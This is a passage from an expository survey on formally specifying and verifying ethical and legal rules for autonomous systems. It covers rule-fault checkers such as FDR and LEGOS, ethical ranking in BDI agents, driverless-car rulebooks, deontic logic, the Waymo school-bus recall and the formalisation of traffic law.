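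Specialists also disagree about which principle a proxy represents. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed four academic experts about rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre. One rule stops the robot from sharing patients' medical data without their consent. The researchers had listed this rule as protecting autonomy, and two of the experts agreed. Another argued that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, and the researchers changed the label.

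No software check could have settled that question, because the word "autonomy" does not appear in the rule. A checker has only the symbol "assents" and the times attached to it. An explicit rule lets people see what the team has substituted for the principle and object to it. A lawyer would find little to correct in "respect autonomy" but can read R3 and ask what happens to somebody who has passed out.

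### Four faults and two checkers

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults that a set of rules can have. A history lists events and measures with their times. Let L be the set of all possible histories that obey every rule.

- Conflict: some history has broken no rule so far, but every way of continuing it breaks one.
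- Redundancy: removing a rule leaves L unchanged.
- Over-restrictiveness: L ∩ P = ∅, where P is the set of histories in which the machine achieves some desirable purpose.
- Insufficiency: L ∩ C ≠ ∅, where C is the set of histories in which some undesirable thing happens, which the researchers call a concern.

A conflict is vacuous if the rule leads to a contradiction every time its trigger occurs, and situational if it does so only in some circumstances. The conflict between R2 and R3 is situational. To illustrate over-restrictiveness, Feng and colleagues imagine a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never achieve the purpose of staying with a fallen person for half an hour.

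One way to find conflicts is to translate each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which an event named "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then runs two rules side by side, allowing an event that appears in both only when both permit it. The rules conflict if they reach a state in which nothing can happen except, at most, the passage of time. Yaman and colleagues tested two rules for the firefighting drone. One required it to fly home within a minute if its battery was nearly empty and the air was below 25°C. The other forbade it to fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR returned a history in which the battery ran low, the alarm sounded 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone could neither fly home nor wait. As with the smoke alarm that precedes a fall, the ban took effect after the obligation but before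 the machine had acted.

FDR also detects when one rule makes another redundant. Checking rules in pairs keeps the number of states manageable, but it misses faults that arise only from three or more rules together. For example, suppose one rule requires a dressing robot to signal as soon as somebody asks for the curtains to be opened, a second requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal, and a third requires it to open them within 30 minutes of the request. The first two rules together make the third redundant, but neither does so alone.

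The second checker, LEGOS, handles the whole set of rules at once. It translates them into first-order logic, which can state that for every event of one type, an event of another type occurs within a certain time. It then searches for a history that satisfies all the formulas. To test for insufficiency, a user adds a description of the concern, and any history that LEGOS finds is an example of the rules failing to prevent it. To test for over-restrictiveness, the user adds a description of the purpose, and the rules are too restrictive if no history exists. In that case LEGOS produces a proof, and the tool highlights the clauses the proof depends on. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) shows that LEGOS also finds the clash between R2 and R3. However, LEGOS does not look for every type of situational conflict, so a clean result does not prove that none exists.

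Both checkers can find redundancies and conflicts in the rules alone. LEGOS can test for the other two faults only if somebody has written down the purpose or the concern. For example, R3 passes unless a stakeholder states that the robot should be able to call on an unconscious person's behalf.

### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS on nine projects, including a drone that treats diseased trees, a hospital triage system, a car that gives way to emergency vehicles, and ALMI. They split their own team into the method's developers and a group who acted as stakeholders: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. For each project, one or two technical stakeholders and one to four non-technical ones wrote between 15 and 39 rules and reviewed them by hand. They then met the developers, who ran the checker, and the two groups went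 through the results together.

The stakeholders wrote 233 rules, and the checker took less than a minute on each set. The paper reports 62 faults overall, although its results by type add up to 68: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness. (Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 faults in what appear to be the same 233 rules.) Human reviewers easily miss conflicts like these, because each involved only two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33 in the project.

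Every project had at least one insufficiency. The stakeholders had to discuss at length whether some concerns were real, such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors. They dismissed six reported insufficiencies because the descriptions of the concerns were too broad. Of the repairs, 60% added a new rule and 23% changed an existing one.

These results are good evidence that careful people write faulty rules and that a checker can find many of the faults. They are weaker evidence that the tool improves on other methods, because the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper and there was no comparison group working without the tool. The count of insufficiencies also depends on how many concerns the stakeholders thought of. After a repair, the checker can prove that the rules prevent each listed concern, but it cannot identify concerns missing from the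 list. Calinescu and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They quote Turing on the impossibility of rules for every circumstance and call for formal criteria for when a team may stop adding rules and defeaters.

### What the names mean

The checkers also treat event names as bare symbols, so they miss conflicts that depend on what the names mean. Suppose one rule requires a device to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning at the same moment. The device cannot usefully do both, but a checker will not detect the conflict because nothing in the logic connects MuteNotifications with SendUserWarning.

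In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), Feng, Marsso and colleagues obtained 103 suggested connections of this kind from a language model for the same nine projects. A group of non-technical stakeholders accepted 53 of them. With the accepted connections added, LEGOS found 13 new faults. Seven were redundancies, and six were vacuous conflicts, meaning rules that led to a contradiction every time their trigger occurred. The first study had reported no vacuous conflicts and had supplied proofs of their absence, which were correct for the symbols but did not account for what people meant by them.

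The same paper suggests that the more thoroughly people write rules, the more they need automatic checking. A lawyer and a doctor followed a systematic method to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. They reviewed the rules by hand, but the final set had 24 conflicts. A philosopher and a psychologist who also had the checker ended with 26 rules for the same robot and no conflicts. Different people wrote the two sets, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

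Language models can also explain a checker's output. FDR reports a conflict as a sequence of events and tocks, which means little to most lawyers. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) used a model to describe each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to remove four planted faults from a set of rules. Both groups removed all four with the model's help, one of them in half the time. On a second set of rules, without the model, each group removed two. Some participants had trouble with the syntax of the suggested repairs.

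The study had only two groups, so the result is preliminary. It also counted a fault as resolved once the rules no longer conflicted. By that measure, deleting R2 would resolve its conflict with R3, even though the robot would then have no duty to report a fire. The suggestions save time, but someone still has to judge whether the repaired rules are what people want.

### Building the rules into a robot

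In stage 4, Calinescu and colleagues use the rules in two ways. Engineers label the training data so the robot learns from examples that obey or break a rule, such as falls with and without assent. They also install guardrails, software that monitors the robot's perceptions and decisions while it runs and blocks any action that breaks a rule. Because the guardrails are separate from the rest of the control software, engineers can change them without retraining the robot.

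Faults can enter at this stage even if the rules are sound. In the paper's description of ALMI, the guardrail for R3′ blocks an emergency call after a fall unless the person assents or a smoke alarm sounds at the same time. R3′ itself has no exception for smoke alarms, and it does not block a call for an unresponsive person. A programmer who worked from the description instead of the rule would bring back the fault that the new measure had repaired, in which the call is blocked because an unresponsive person cannot assent.

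De Sanctis and colleagues avoid part of this risk by having the robot use the formal rules directly. Their example, a humanoid robot, guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. A separate program, the enforcer, converts the robot's sensor data into the conditions used in the rules and works out which obligations apply. It then sends the robot tasks that override its current plans. The rules are written as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that a computer can execute, so engineers can replace them while the robot is running.

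The researchers tested nine rules on 750 random combinations of conditions. The enforcer produced the expected obligation every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds and a maximum of 104, which is negligible for rules that allow minutes for a response. However, the expected answers came from the rules, and a test program supplied the conditions in place of the robot's perception. The result therefore shows that the enforcer applies the nine rules faithfully, but not whether the robot can recognise a distressed patient or whether nine rules are enough. De Sanctis and colleagues explicitly assume that the set is complete. They define the robot's state as respecting ethics when no rule is triggered, so the enforcer cannot detect a wrong that the rules omit.

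Faithful execution also depends on what "unless" means. One of the nine rules applies when a patient is not exercising, and tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. It has three defeaters:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages the patient.
- If it has already done so, it asks what the patient wants.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

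In Yaman and colleagues' language, the last true defeater applies, so the nurse is always called when there is a physical problem. In the enforcer, a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are true, so a patient who finishes every repetition but is in pain gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to prevent needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. An ethicist who approved the rule in English might have meant either version.

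### Checking the robot's design

Stage 5 compares the rules with a model of the robot. Engineers draw the control software as a diagram of states and transitions in the RoboChart language, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. FDR then checks each rule separately. It ignores events that the rule does not mention and checks whether the rule allows every timed sequence of the remaining events that the model can produce. The robot may do other things, as long as it does what the rule requires in time.

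Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI in which the engineers inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. FDR found that this design violated R3 and returned a counterexample. In the counterexample, where one tock represents a minute, the robot tells the user that it is mealtime and begins to fetch the ingredients before the user falls.

| Tocks since the fall | Event |
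|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the person on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The person assents, and the robot calls for help |

The call comes after five minutes, but R3 allows only four. R3′, the repaired rule, has the same limit for a person who assents, so the design violates it too. The engineers have to change the design so that the robot drops a minor task immediately.

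Sometimes a counterexample shows that people have not yet decided what they want. Yaman and colleagues checked a robot that helps people dress. If the robot abandons the dressing, one rule gives it two minutes to get the person's agreement to try again. If the person does not agree in that time, the robot must call support, provided the person assents. The engineer also required the robot to call support within a minute if the person fell and agreed to the call. FDR found a case in which a person fell and the robot then abandoned the dressing. The engineer's deadline required a call within a minute, but the retry rule forbade one until the two minutes had passed, because a rule in the formal language blocks the events it mentions until their turn comes. In ordinary English, "agree to retry within two minutes, otherwise call support" hardly seems to forbid an earlier call. The researchers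 suggest asking the stakeholders whether the one-minute deadline is too strict. If it is not, the engineers could treat a call about a fall and a call about dressing as different events.

A positive result at this stage means the modelled software obeys the rules, provided that measures such as "assents" and "responsive" have the right values. ALMI's speech recognition could mistake a "no" for a "yes" without affecting the proof. FDR may not finish if the model has too many states, in which case engineers can try theorem proving or fall back on simulation and tests.

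If the team cannot complete some stage, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a positive outcome, because it keeps a machine that can violate people's norms from being deployed. This argument is convincing when nobody needs the robot. But if a person who lives alone falls, there may be nobody to call for help without the robot, even an imperfect one, and the rules would not count this as a violation because they apply only to a deployed robot.

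## Proving that a machine ranks its duties correctly

When a person has fallen and refuses help while the smoke alarm is sounding, a robot has two duties that it may not be able to fulfil together. A team can write a defeater for that case, but not for every pair of duties in every emergency. It can instead rank the duties once and have the machine compare its options by that ranking whenever it cannot fulfil them all. A verifier can then try to prove that the machine always chooses the best option under that ranking. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents such a proof for software that controls an unmanned aircraft.

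### An aircraft with no brakes

Conventional control software steers the aircraft, and a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent makes the high-level decisions. A BDI agent is a program that chooses what to do based on three kinds of stored data. Its beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, such as "the brakes have failed", and may be incomplete or false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A programmer also supplies plans, which specify what the agent does when it has certain beliefs and goals.

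The researchers assume that these ordinary plans are ethical and that verifiers have already checked them against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. The ranking matters only when no plan applies or the current one is failing. The agent then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

An earlier paper on the same approach, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed into the area on the right. The policy has four principles, numbered from the least serious to violate to the most serious:

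1. Do not damage your own aircraft.
2. Do not collide with airport hardware.
3. Do not collide with people.
4. Do not collide with manned aircraft.

| Route | Principles at risk | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Turn right | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Continue straight on | 4 | 4 |

The agent turns left because it compares plans by the most serious principle that each puts at risk. If that principle is equally serious for two plans, the agent prefers the plan with fewer violations at that level. If those numbers are also equal, it compares violations at the next level down. This means that no amount of damage to runway lights can outweigh a collision with one person.

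The ranking ignores probability, so a slight risk of violating principle 4 counts the same as a certain violation. If an obstacle blocked the left side, the agent would turn right, towards the member of staff, even when the manned aircraft would almost certainly be clear of the runway in time.

### What the agent believes

Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF explores the program code that will run on the machine, so engineers do not need to draw a separate model of the agent. Its specifications use temporal logic with extra operators for the agent's stored data, including B *p* for "the agent believes *p*". On the runway, one such specification might be:

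□(turns right → ¬B(left is available))

In words, the agent never turns right while it believes it could turn left. More generally, the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the property.

The 2016 paper proves that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooks a second member of staff on the left, the agent turns towards that person and the property still holds. It also holds if the planner misses a fourth route that would have harmed nobody. The proof covers every step from beliefs to choice, but not the truth of the beliefs, which depends on the sensors and the planner.

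### A robot, a hole and two stand-ins for people

A robot can also rank actions by simulating their consequences. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to cross an arena with a hole in it while others, standing in for people, headed towards the hole. The robot could save a stand-in by moving into its path, because the stand-ins were programmed to avoid collisions. It saved a single stand-in every time, but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

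Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check. The new version keeps only the actions with the best predicted outcome for humans, then narrows these to the ones best for the robot. In one check, they tested the engine without any particular surroundings, giving it four abstract actions that could each lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. AJPF explored all 65,536 possibilities, 16 for each action. The engine never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every other action.

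The researchers also placed the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. Two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. AJPF proved that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first human never fell in, but the second did with probability 0.71875.

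Both results are correct. The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until one of the humans had moved. By then it had gone to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and the hole lay between it and the second human. The engine judges one action at a time and, as the paper acknowledges, cannot recognise an action that will leave it with only bad options later. The robot therefore failed to save someone in 72% of runs, even though the engine ranked every choice correctly.

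*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tests a related design on physical robots. Earlier ethical layers could only veto actions proposed by the rest of the software, so a robot might do nothing while somebody walked into danger. In the new design, a simulation predicts where the human is going. If the destination is dangerous, a planner proposes points where the robot could intercept them. A BDI program then ranks the proposals by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. The paper uses these laws as a familiar test case and does not recommend them for real machines.

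Bremner and colleagues report that the robot made correct decisions by Asimov's laws in a series of experiments, and that its controller was the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the proof. The checker gave the ranking program two or three candidate tasks with every combination of comparisons between them, such as which task kept the human further from danger. Whenever the program chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. The proof that the robot obeys the laws does not settle what it should do if two people are in danger and it can save only one, because the laws themselves do not cover that case.

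### Rules with only a partial order

The aircraft's policy compares every principle with every other. A driverless car may need dozens of rules, and there may be no good reason to rank some of them above others. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, allows designers to leave such pairs unranked. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Each rule *r* gives a trajectory *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is zero if the trajectory respects the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, *x* scores better on some rule of higher priority:

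*x* ≼ *y* if and only if, for every *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), some *r*′ above *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

Suppose a woman is crouching beside a parked car to change a tyre. A driverless car can stay in its lane and pass 0.9 metres from her, or cross the solid centre line for three seconds to give her more room. The rulebook has three rules. It ranks Hit above Gap and Line, but doesn't rank Gap and Line against each other.

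| Rule | What the score measures | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | impact speed with a person, km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | metres short of a 1.5-metre clearance | 0.6 | 0 |
| Line | seconds over the centre line | 0 | 3 |

Staying in the lane is worse than crossing on Gap. Only Hit ranks above Gap, and the two trajectories tie on Hit, so staying is not at least as good as crossing. Crossing is worse on Line, so by the same reasoning it is not at least as good as staying. The rulebook therefore permits either. If crossing the line would make the car hit an approaching cyclist at 20 km/h, staying in the lane would be better on Hit. That would outweigh being worse on Gap, so the rulebook would require the car to stay in its lane.

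If a city later ranked Gap above Line, the car would have to cross the line when the road was clear, but the verdict in the cyclist's case would not change. Adding priorities between unranked rules never reverses an existing preference in the rulebook, so a designer can leave a question open until somebody with the authority settles it.

Software should not treat two trajectories as equally good just because the rulebook does not rank them. A third option is to stay in the lane and pass only 0.5 metres from the woman. This is worse than passing at 0.9 metres, but the rulebook ranks neither of them against crossing the line. Software that treated unranked options as ties could switch from 0.9 metres to crossing the line, and then from crossing the line to 0.5 metres, which is worse than where it started. A verifier should prove that the car never chooses a trajectory when it has found a strictly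 better one.

### Duties that begin when a rule is broken

A ranking determines which rule to break when a machine must break one, but some duties arise only because someone has broken a rule. For example, a driver who hits someone must stop and help. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. It differs from a defeater, which cancels a rule so that departing from it isn't wrong. The rule against hitting people still applies after a collision, and the driver has violated it. A contrary-to-duty obligation also differs from a lower-ranked principle in the aircraft's policy. Dennis and colleagues point out that all their principles apply at once, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after a violation.

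Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*". In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the standard version cannot handle some ordinary sets of duties. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if and only if he goes. A similar set for a car, where *h* means that it hits someone and *s* means that it stops in the road, is:

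- C1: O¬*h*. The car ought not to hit anyone.
- C2: O(¬*h* → ¬*s*). It ought to be that if the car hits nobody, it does not stop in the road.
- C3: *h* → O*s*. If the car hits someone, it ought to stop.
- C4: *h*. The car hits someone.

The four statements seem consistent in English, but standard deontic logic derives O¬*s* from C1 and C2, and O*s* from C3 and C4. This is a contradiction because the logic does not allow conflicting obligations.

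Rewriting the conditionals creates a different problem. If C3 becomes O(*h* → *s*), to match C2, it follows from C1 and adds nothing. C1 also implies O(*h* → ¬*s*), which means that if the car hits someone, it ought to drive on. If C2 becomes ¬*h* → O¬*s*, to match C3, then C4 makes it trivially true, although the English sentence is a substantive claim.

The trouble arises because, in this logic, O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, and in an ideal world the car hits nobody. The logic therefore cannot describe the best response to a collision. Many later systems use a conditional obligation, O(*s* | *h*), which is true if the car stops in the best of the worlds where it hits someone. This requires a ranking of imperfect worlds, much as the aircraft's agent needs a ranking of imperfect plans.

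Engineers can often avoid the paradox by referring to time. The formula □(*h* → ◇≤1 *s*) requires the car to stop within a second after any collision, which does not conflict with a duty to keep moving beforehand. This works less well when the violation and the lesser duty happen at the same time. In James Forrester's 1984 example, if you murder someone, you ought to murder them gently. Similarly, if a car hits something, it ought to hit it slowly. Since hitting something slowly entails hitting it, it follows in standard deontic logic that a car that hits something ought to hit it.

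Researchers continue to combine obligations with model checking. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) model an autonomous system by its obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions and check the model with temporal logic. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a deontic temporal logic that Priya and Rao have applied to loan predictions and to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

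### The house that would not evacuate

All these methods need someone to supply the ranking, and people disagree about some dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people change their answer when the story changes slightly, and no answer is generally accepted. A verifier cannot prove that a machine chooses correctly if nobody can say which choice is correct.

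Dennis and Fisher argue that a machine still needs further proof even if its developers ask the people affected for their values and priorities, write these into the machine explicitly, and have the same people approve the result. A fault in a smart-home program they had developed with colleagues led them to reject the view that such a machine is correct by construction.

The program could switch on lights and tell people to evacuate. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine requires, among other things, that the good outweigh the bad and that nothing bad be the means to the good. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

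In one scenario, a fire starts when it is dark. Switching on the lights and calling an evacuation scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the good outweighs the bad. But people need the lights on to see their way out. This makes a slightly bad consequence the means to a good one, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

Each entry in the model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. The developers did not expect the problem and could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now favour treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves would no longer count as bad.

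They conclude that ethical machines still need verification, and they identify two classes of property to check:

- Implementation properties: the machine applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical option according to that theory.
- Scenario properties: the machine does the right thing in cases where people have identified the right answer, for example by always evacuating the house in a fire, by day or night.

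Checking implementation properties is verification, while checking scenario properties is closer to validation. The smart home, for example, correctly applied the principle of double effect but failed to evacuate. The aircraft researchers checked both kinds of property. In an emergency landing scenario, the model checker tried every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

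The program listing in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* shows how a mistaken ranking could pass a proof that the agent obeys its ranking. The listing numbers the four runway principles in the opposite order to the text, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. If an agent applied the text's rule to those numbers, it would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and the proof would still succeed. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed listing. If it were in the real program, a scenario property would catch it.

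The smart-home case is good evidence against approving rules just by reading them, but weaker evidence against approval in general, because anyone who saw that the house would not evacuate people would have objected. Scenario properties are useful because they show people such outcomes, but they work only where people agree on what should happen. For the trolley problem, a verifier can prove that the machine follows the ranking it was given, but has no agreed outcome against which to check the ranking itself.

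### A school bus with its stop arm out

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must generally stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still active. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to features meant to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars then calculated that they were impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of its way.

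The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that the need to avoid impeding other vehicles no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

In the terms used for the aircraft, the August release changed the car's beliefs, and the new beliefs exposed a bad ranking. Waymo's filing does not describe how the software represents priorities, so any comparison with a BDI agent is loose. But if the software had an explicit ranking, a proof that the car obeyed it could have succeeded both before and after the release. A more useful scenario property would have been "a car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped while the signals are active, whatever it predicts about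 other vehicles". Tests with the old prediction software might never have triggered the fault, so to find it before August, a checker would have had to vary the predictions freely, as AJPF varied the outcomes for the consequence engine.

Incidents continued after the priority changed. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past while students were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The new ranking could still have worked as intended, because the assistant had given the car false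 information about the signals.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, gives the query's number as RQ26006 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has "received no citations since March". The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. If most of the later cases resemble the one in January, Waymo needs to improve the information its cars act on, and changing the ranking again would not help.

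## Traffic law as a formal specification

Traffic law, which includes the duty to stop for a school bus, is probably the normative text that researchers have formalised most fully. It covers a narrow activity, and many of its rules already refer to speeds, distances and signals. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which researchers worked with a carmaker, a law firm and BTC Embedded Systems to produce 111 formal rules from the German rules for highway driving. They had to clarify the legal terms first, because even a rule about distance may not contain a number.

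### From "sufficient distance" to a formula

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty of 1968, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front, so that they can avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, asks how large this distance is and sets out a method for making such rules exact. The first step is to write the rule in temporal logic without deciding what its terms mean. The second is to define each term in Isabelle, a theorem prover. For the Convention's rule, the first step might give:

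□(follows → gap ≥ *d*)

In words, whenever the car follows another vehicle, the gap between them is at least *d*. To define *d*, let the follower's speed be *v*₁ and the leader's *v*₂, let their braking decelerations be *a*₁ and *a*₂, and let the follower take time δ to react. A natural definition is the distance the follower needs to stop, minus the distance the leader needs:

*d* = *v*₁δ + *v*₁²/2*a*₁ − *v*₂²/2*a*₂

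If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the follower reacts in one second, the result depends heavily on how hard each car brakes.

| Assumption about braking | *a*₁ (m/s²) | *a*₂ (m/s²) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake equally hard | 7 | 7 | 28 m |
| The leader has better brakes | 6 | 8 | 44 m |
| The leader hits a wall and stops dead | 7 | unlimited | 83 m |

All three distances are defensible readings of "suddenly slow down or stop".

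The formula is also wrong because it compares only the cars' stopping positions. Suppose the follower is travelling at 28 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 13 metres. But the follower is faster than the leader for the first three seconds and gains 17 metres on it in that time. If the follower starts 15 metres behind, it hits the leader, although according to the formula it should stop 2 metres short. Errors like this are a good reason to prove that a definition of safe distance prevents collisions, as Rizaldi does in Isabelle. Rizaldi criticises an earlier verification project for assuming that 5 metres was safe, a distance that a car at 100 km/h covers in less than a fifth of a second.

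Anyone who formalises the Convention's rule also has to settle several points that its text leaves open:

- whether a car that straddles two lanes is following the vehicle in either of them
- how quickly the follower reacts
- how hard each vehicle can brake, and whether rain changes the figure
- whether the leader can stop faster than its brakes allow
- how long a driver has to restore the gap after another car cuts in

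The last point determines who breaks the rule. If a car pulls in 10 metres ahead of a careful driver, the gap is suddenly too small, and the formula counts the careful driver as the violator. One remedy is to suspend the rule for a few seconds:

□((follows ∧ ¬recent-cut-in) → gap ≥ *d*)

Someone must then decide how long a cut-in counts as recent. For details like this, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues draw on the Vienna Convention and court decisions as well as the German regulations in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, which covers German motorways.

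Overtaking requires more choices. The German rule, in Rizaldi's translation, forbids a driver who moves left to endanger anyone following, and requires the driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". These two duties might become:

- □(moves-left → gap-behind ≥ *d*)
- □(room-to-return → ◇≤*t* in-right-lane)

The first formula replaces "endanger" with the safe-distance calculation, in which the overtaking car is now the leader. This is cautious, because at 100 km/h with equal brakes the car needs 28 metres behind it, another 28 metres in front by the Convention's rule, and room for its own length, which makes a gap of about 60 metres in the left lane. In dense traffic such a gap may never appear, so a car that obeyed both formulas could stay behind a slow lorry for the whole journey. The second formula needs a value for *t*, which the statute does not supply. It also needs a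 way to tell which lane the car is in, so Rizaldi formalised the geometry of lanes and proved a lane-detection function correct.

### Holding human drivers to the formula

A common rule of thumb in Germany is to keep a distance in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Fines at that speed begin when the gap falls below half of this, or 25 metres. German police use this threshold, not the formula, to decide whether a driver is too close. The next table compares the fine threshold with the formula, assuming that both cars travel at 100 km/h and brake equally hard.

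| Gap | Formula with a 1-second reaction | Formula with a 0.5-second reaction | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | satisfied | satisfied | no |
| 26 m | violated | satisfied | no |
| 20 m | violated | satisfied | yes |

A driverless car that reacts in half a second could follow at 20 metres with a valid proof that it would not hit the car in front, and still be close enough to incur a fine. The proof shows that the car meets the Convention's stated purpose, but the authorities enforce a customary following distance based on human reaction times.

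The same problem affects attempts to measure how well people obey formal rules. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. Traffic recordings typically contain positions and speeds but not drivers' reaction times or their cars' braking ability, so researchers have to assume these values. A driver who stays 26 metres behind the car ahead at 100 km/h violates the safe-distance rule for the entire recording if the assumed reaction time is 1 second, but never violates it if the assumed time is 0.9 seconds. A compliance rate for human drivers is therefore hard to interpret without the assumed values, and a low rate may show that the formula is stricter than the law in practice.

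### Terms with and without a measurement

Some legal terms, such as a limit of 50 km/h, can be checked with an instrument, although a car must also know where the limit begins. "Sufficient distance" becomes measurable once people agree on a convention, and legislators sometimes supply one. The German overtaking rule used to require only "sufficient" side clearance, but since 2020 motor vehicles passing pedestrians and cyclists have had to leave at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. Evaluative terms are harder because they call for a judgement about the whole situation. The German regulations open by requiring "constant caution and mutual consideration", and forbid drivers to inconvenience others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. The problem of open texture arises again here, because no instrument measures consideration and an agreed number would not capture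 it.

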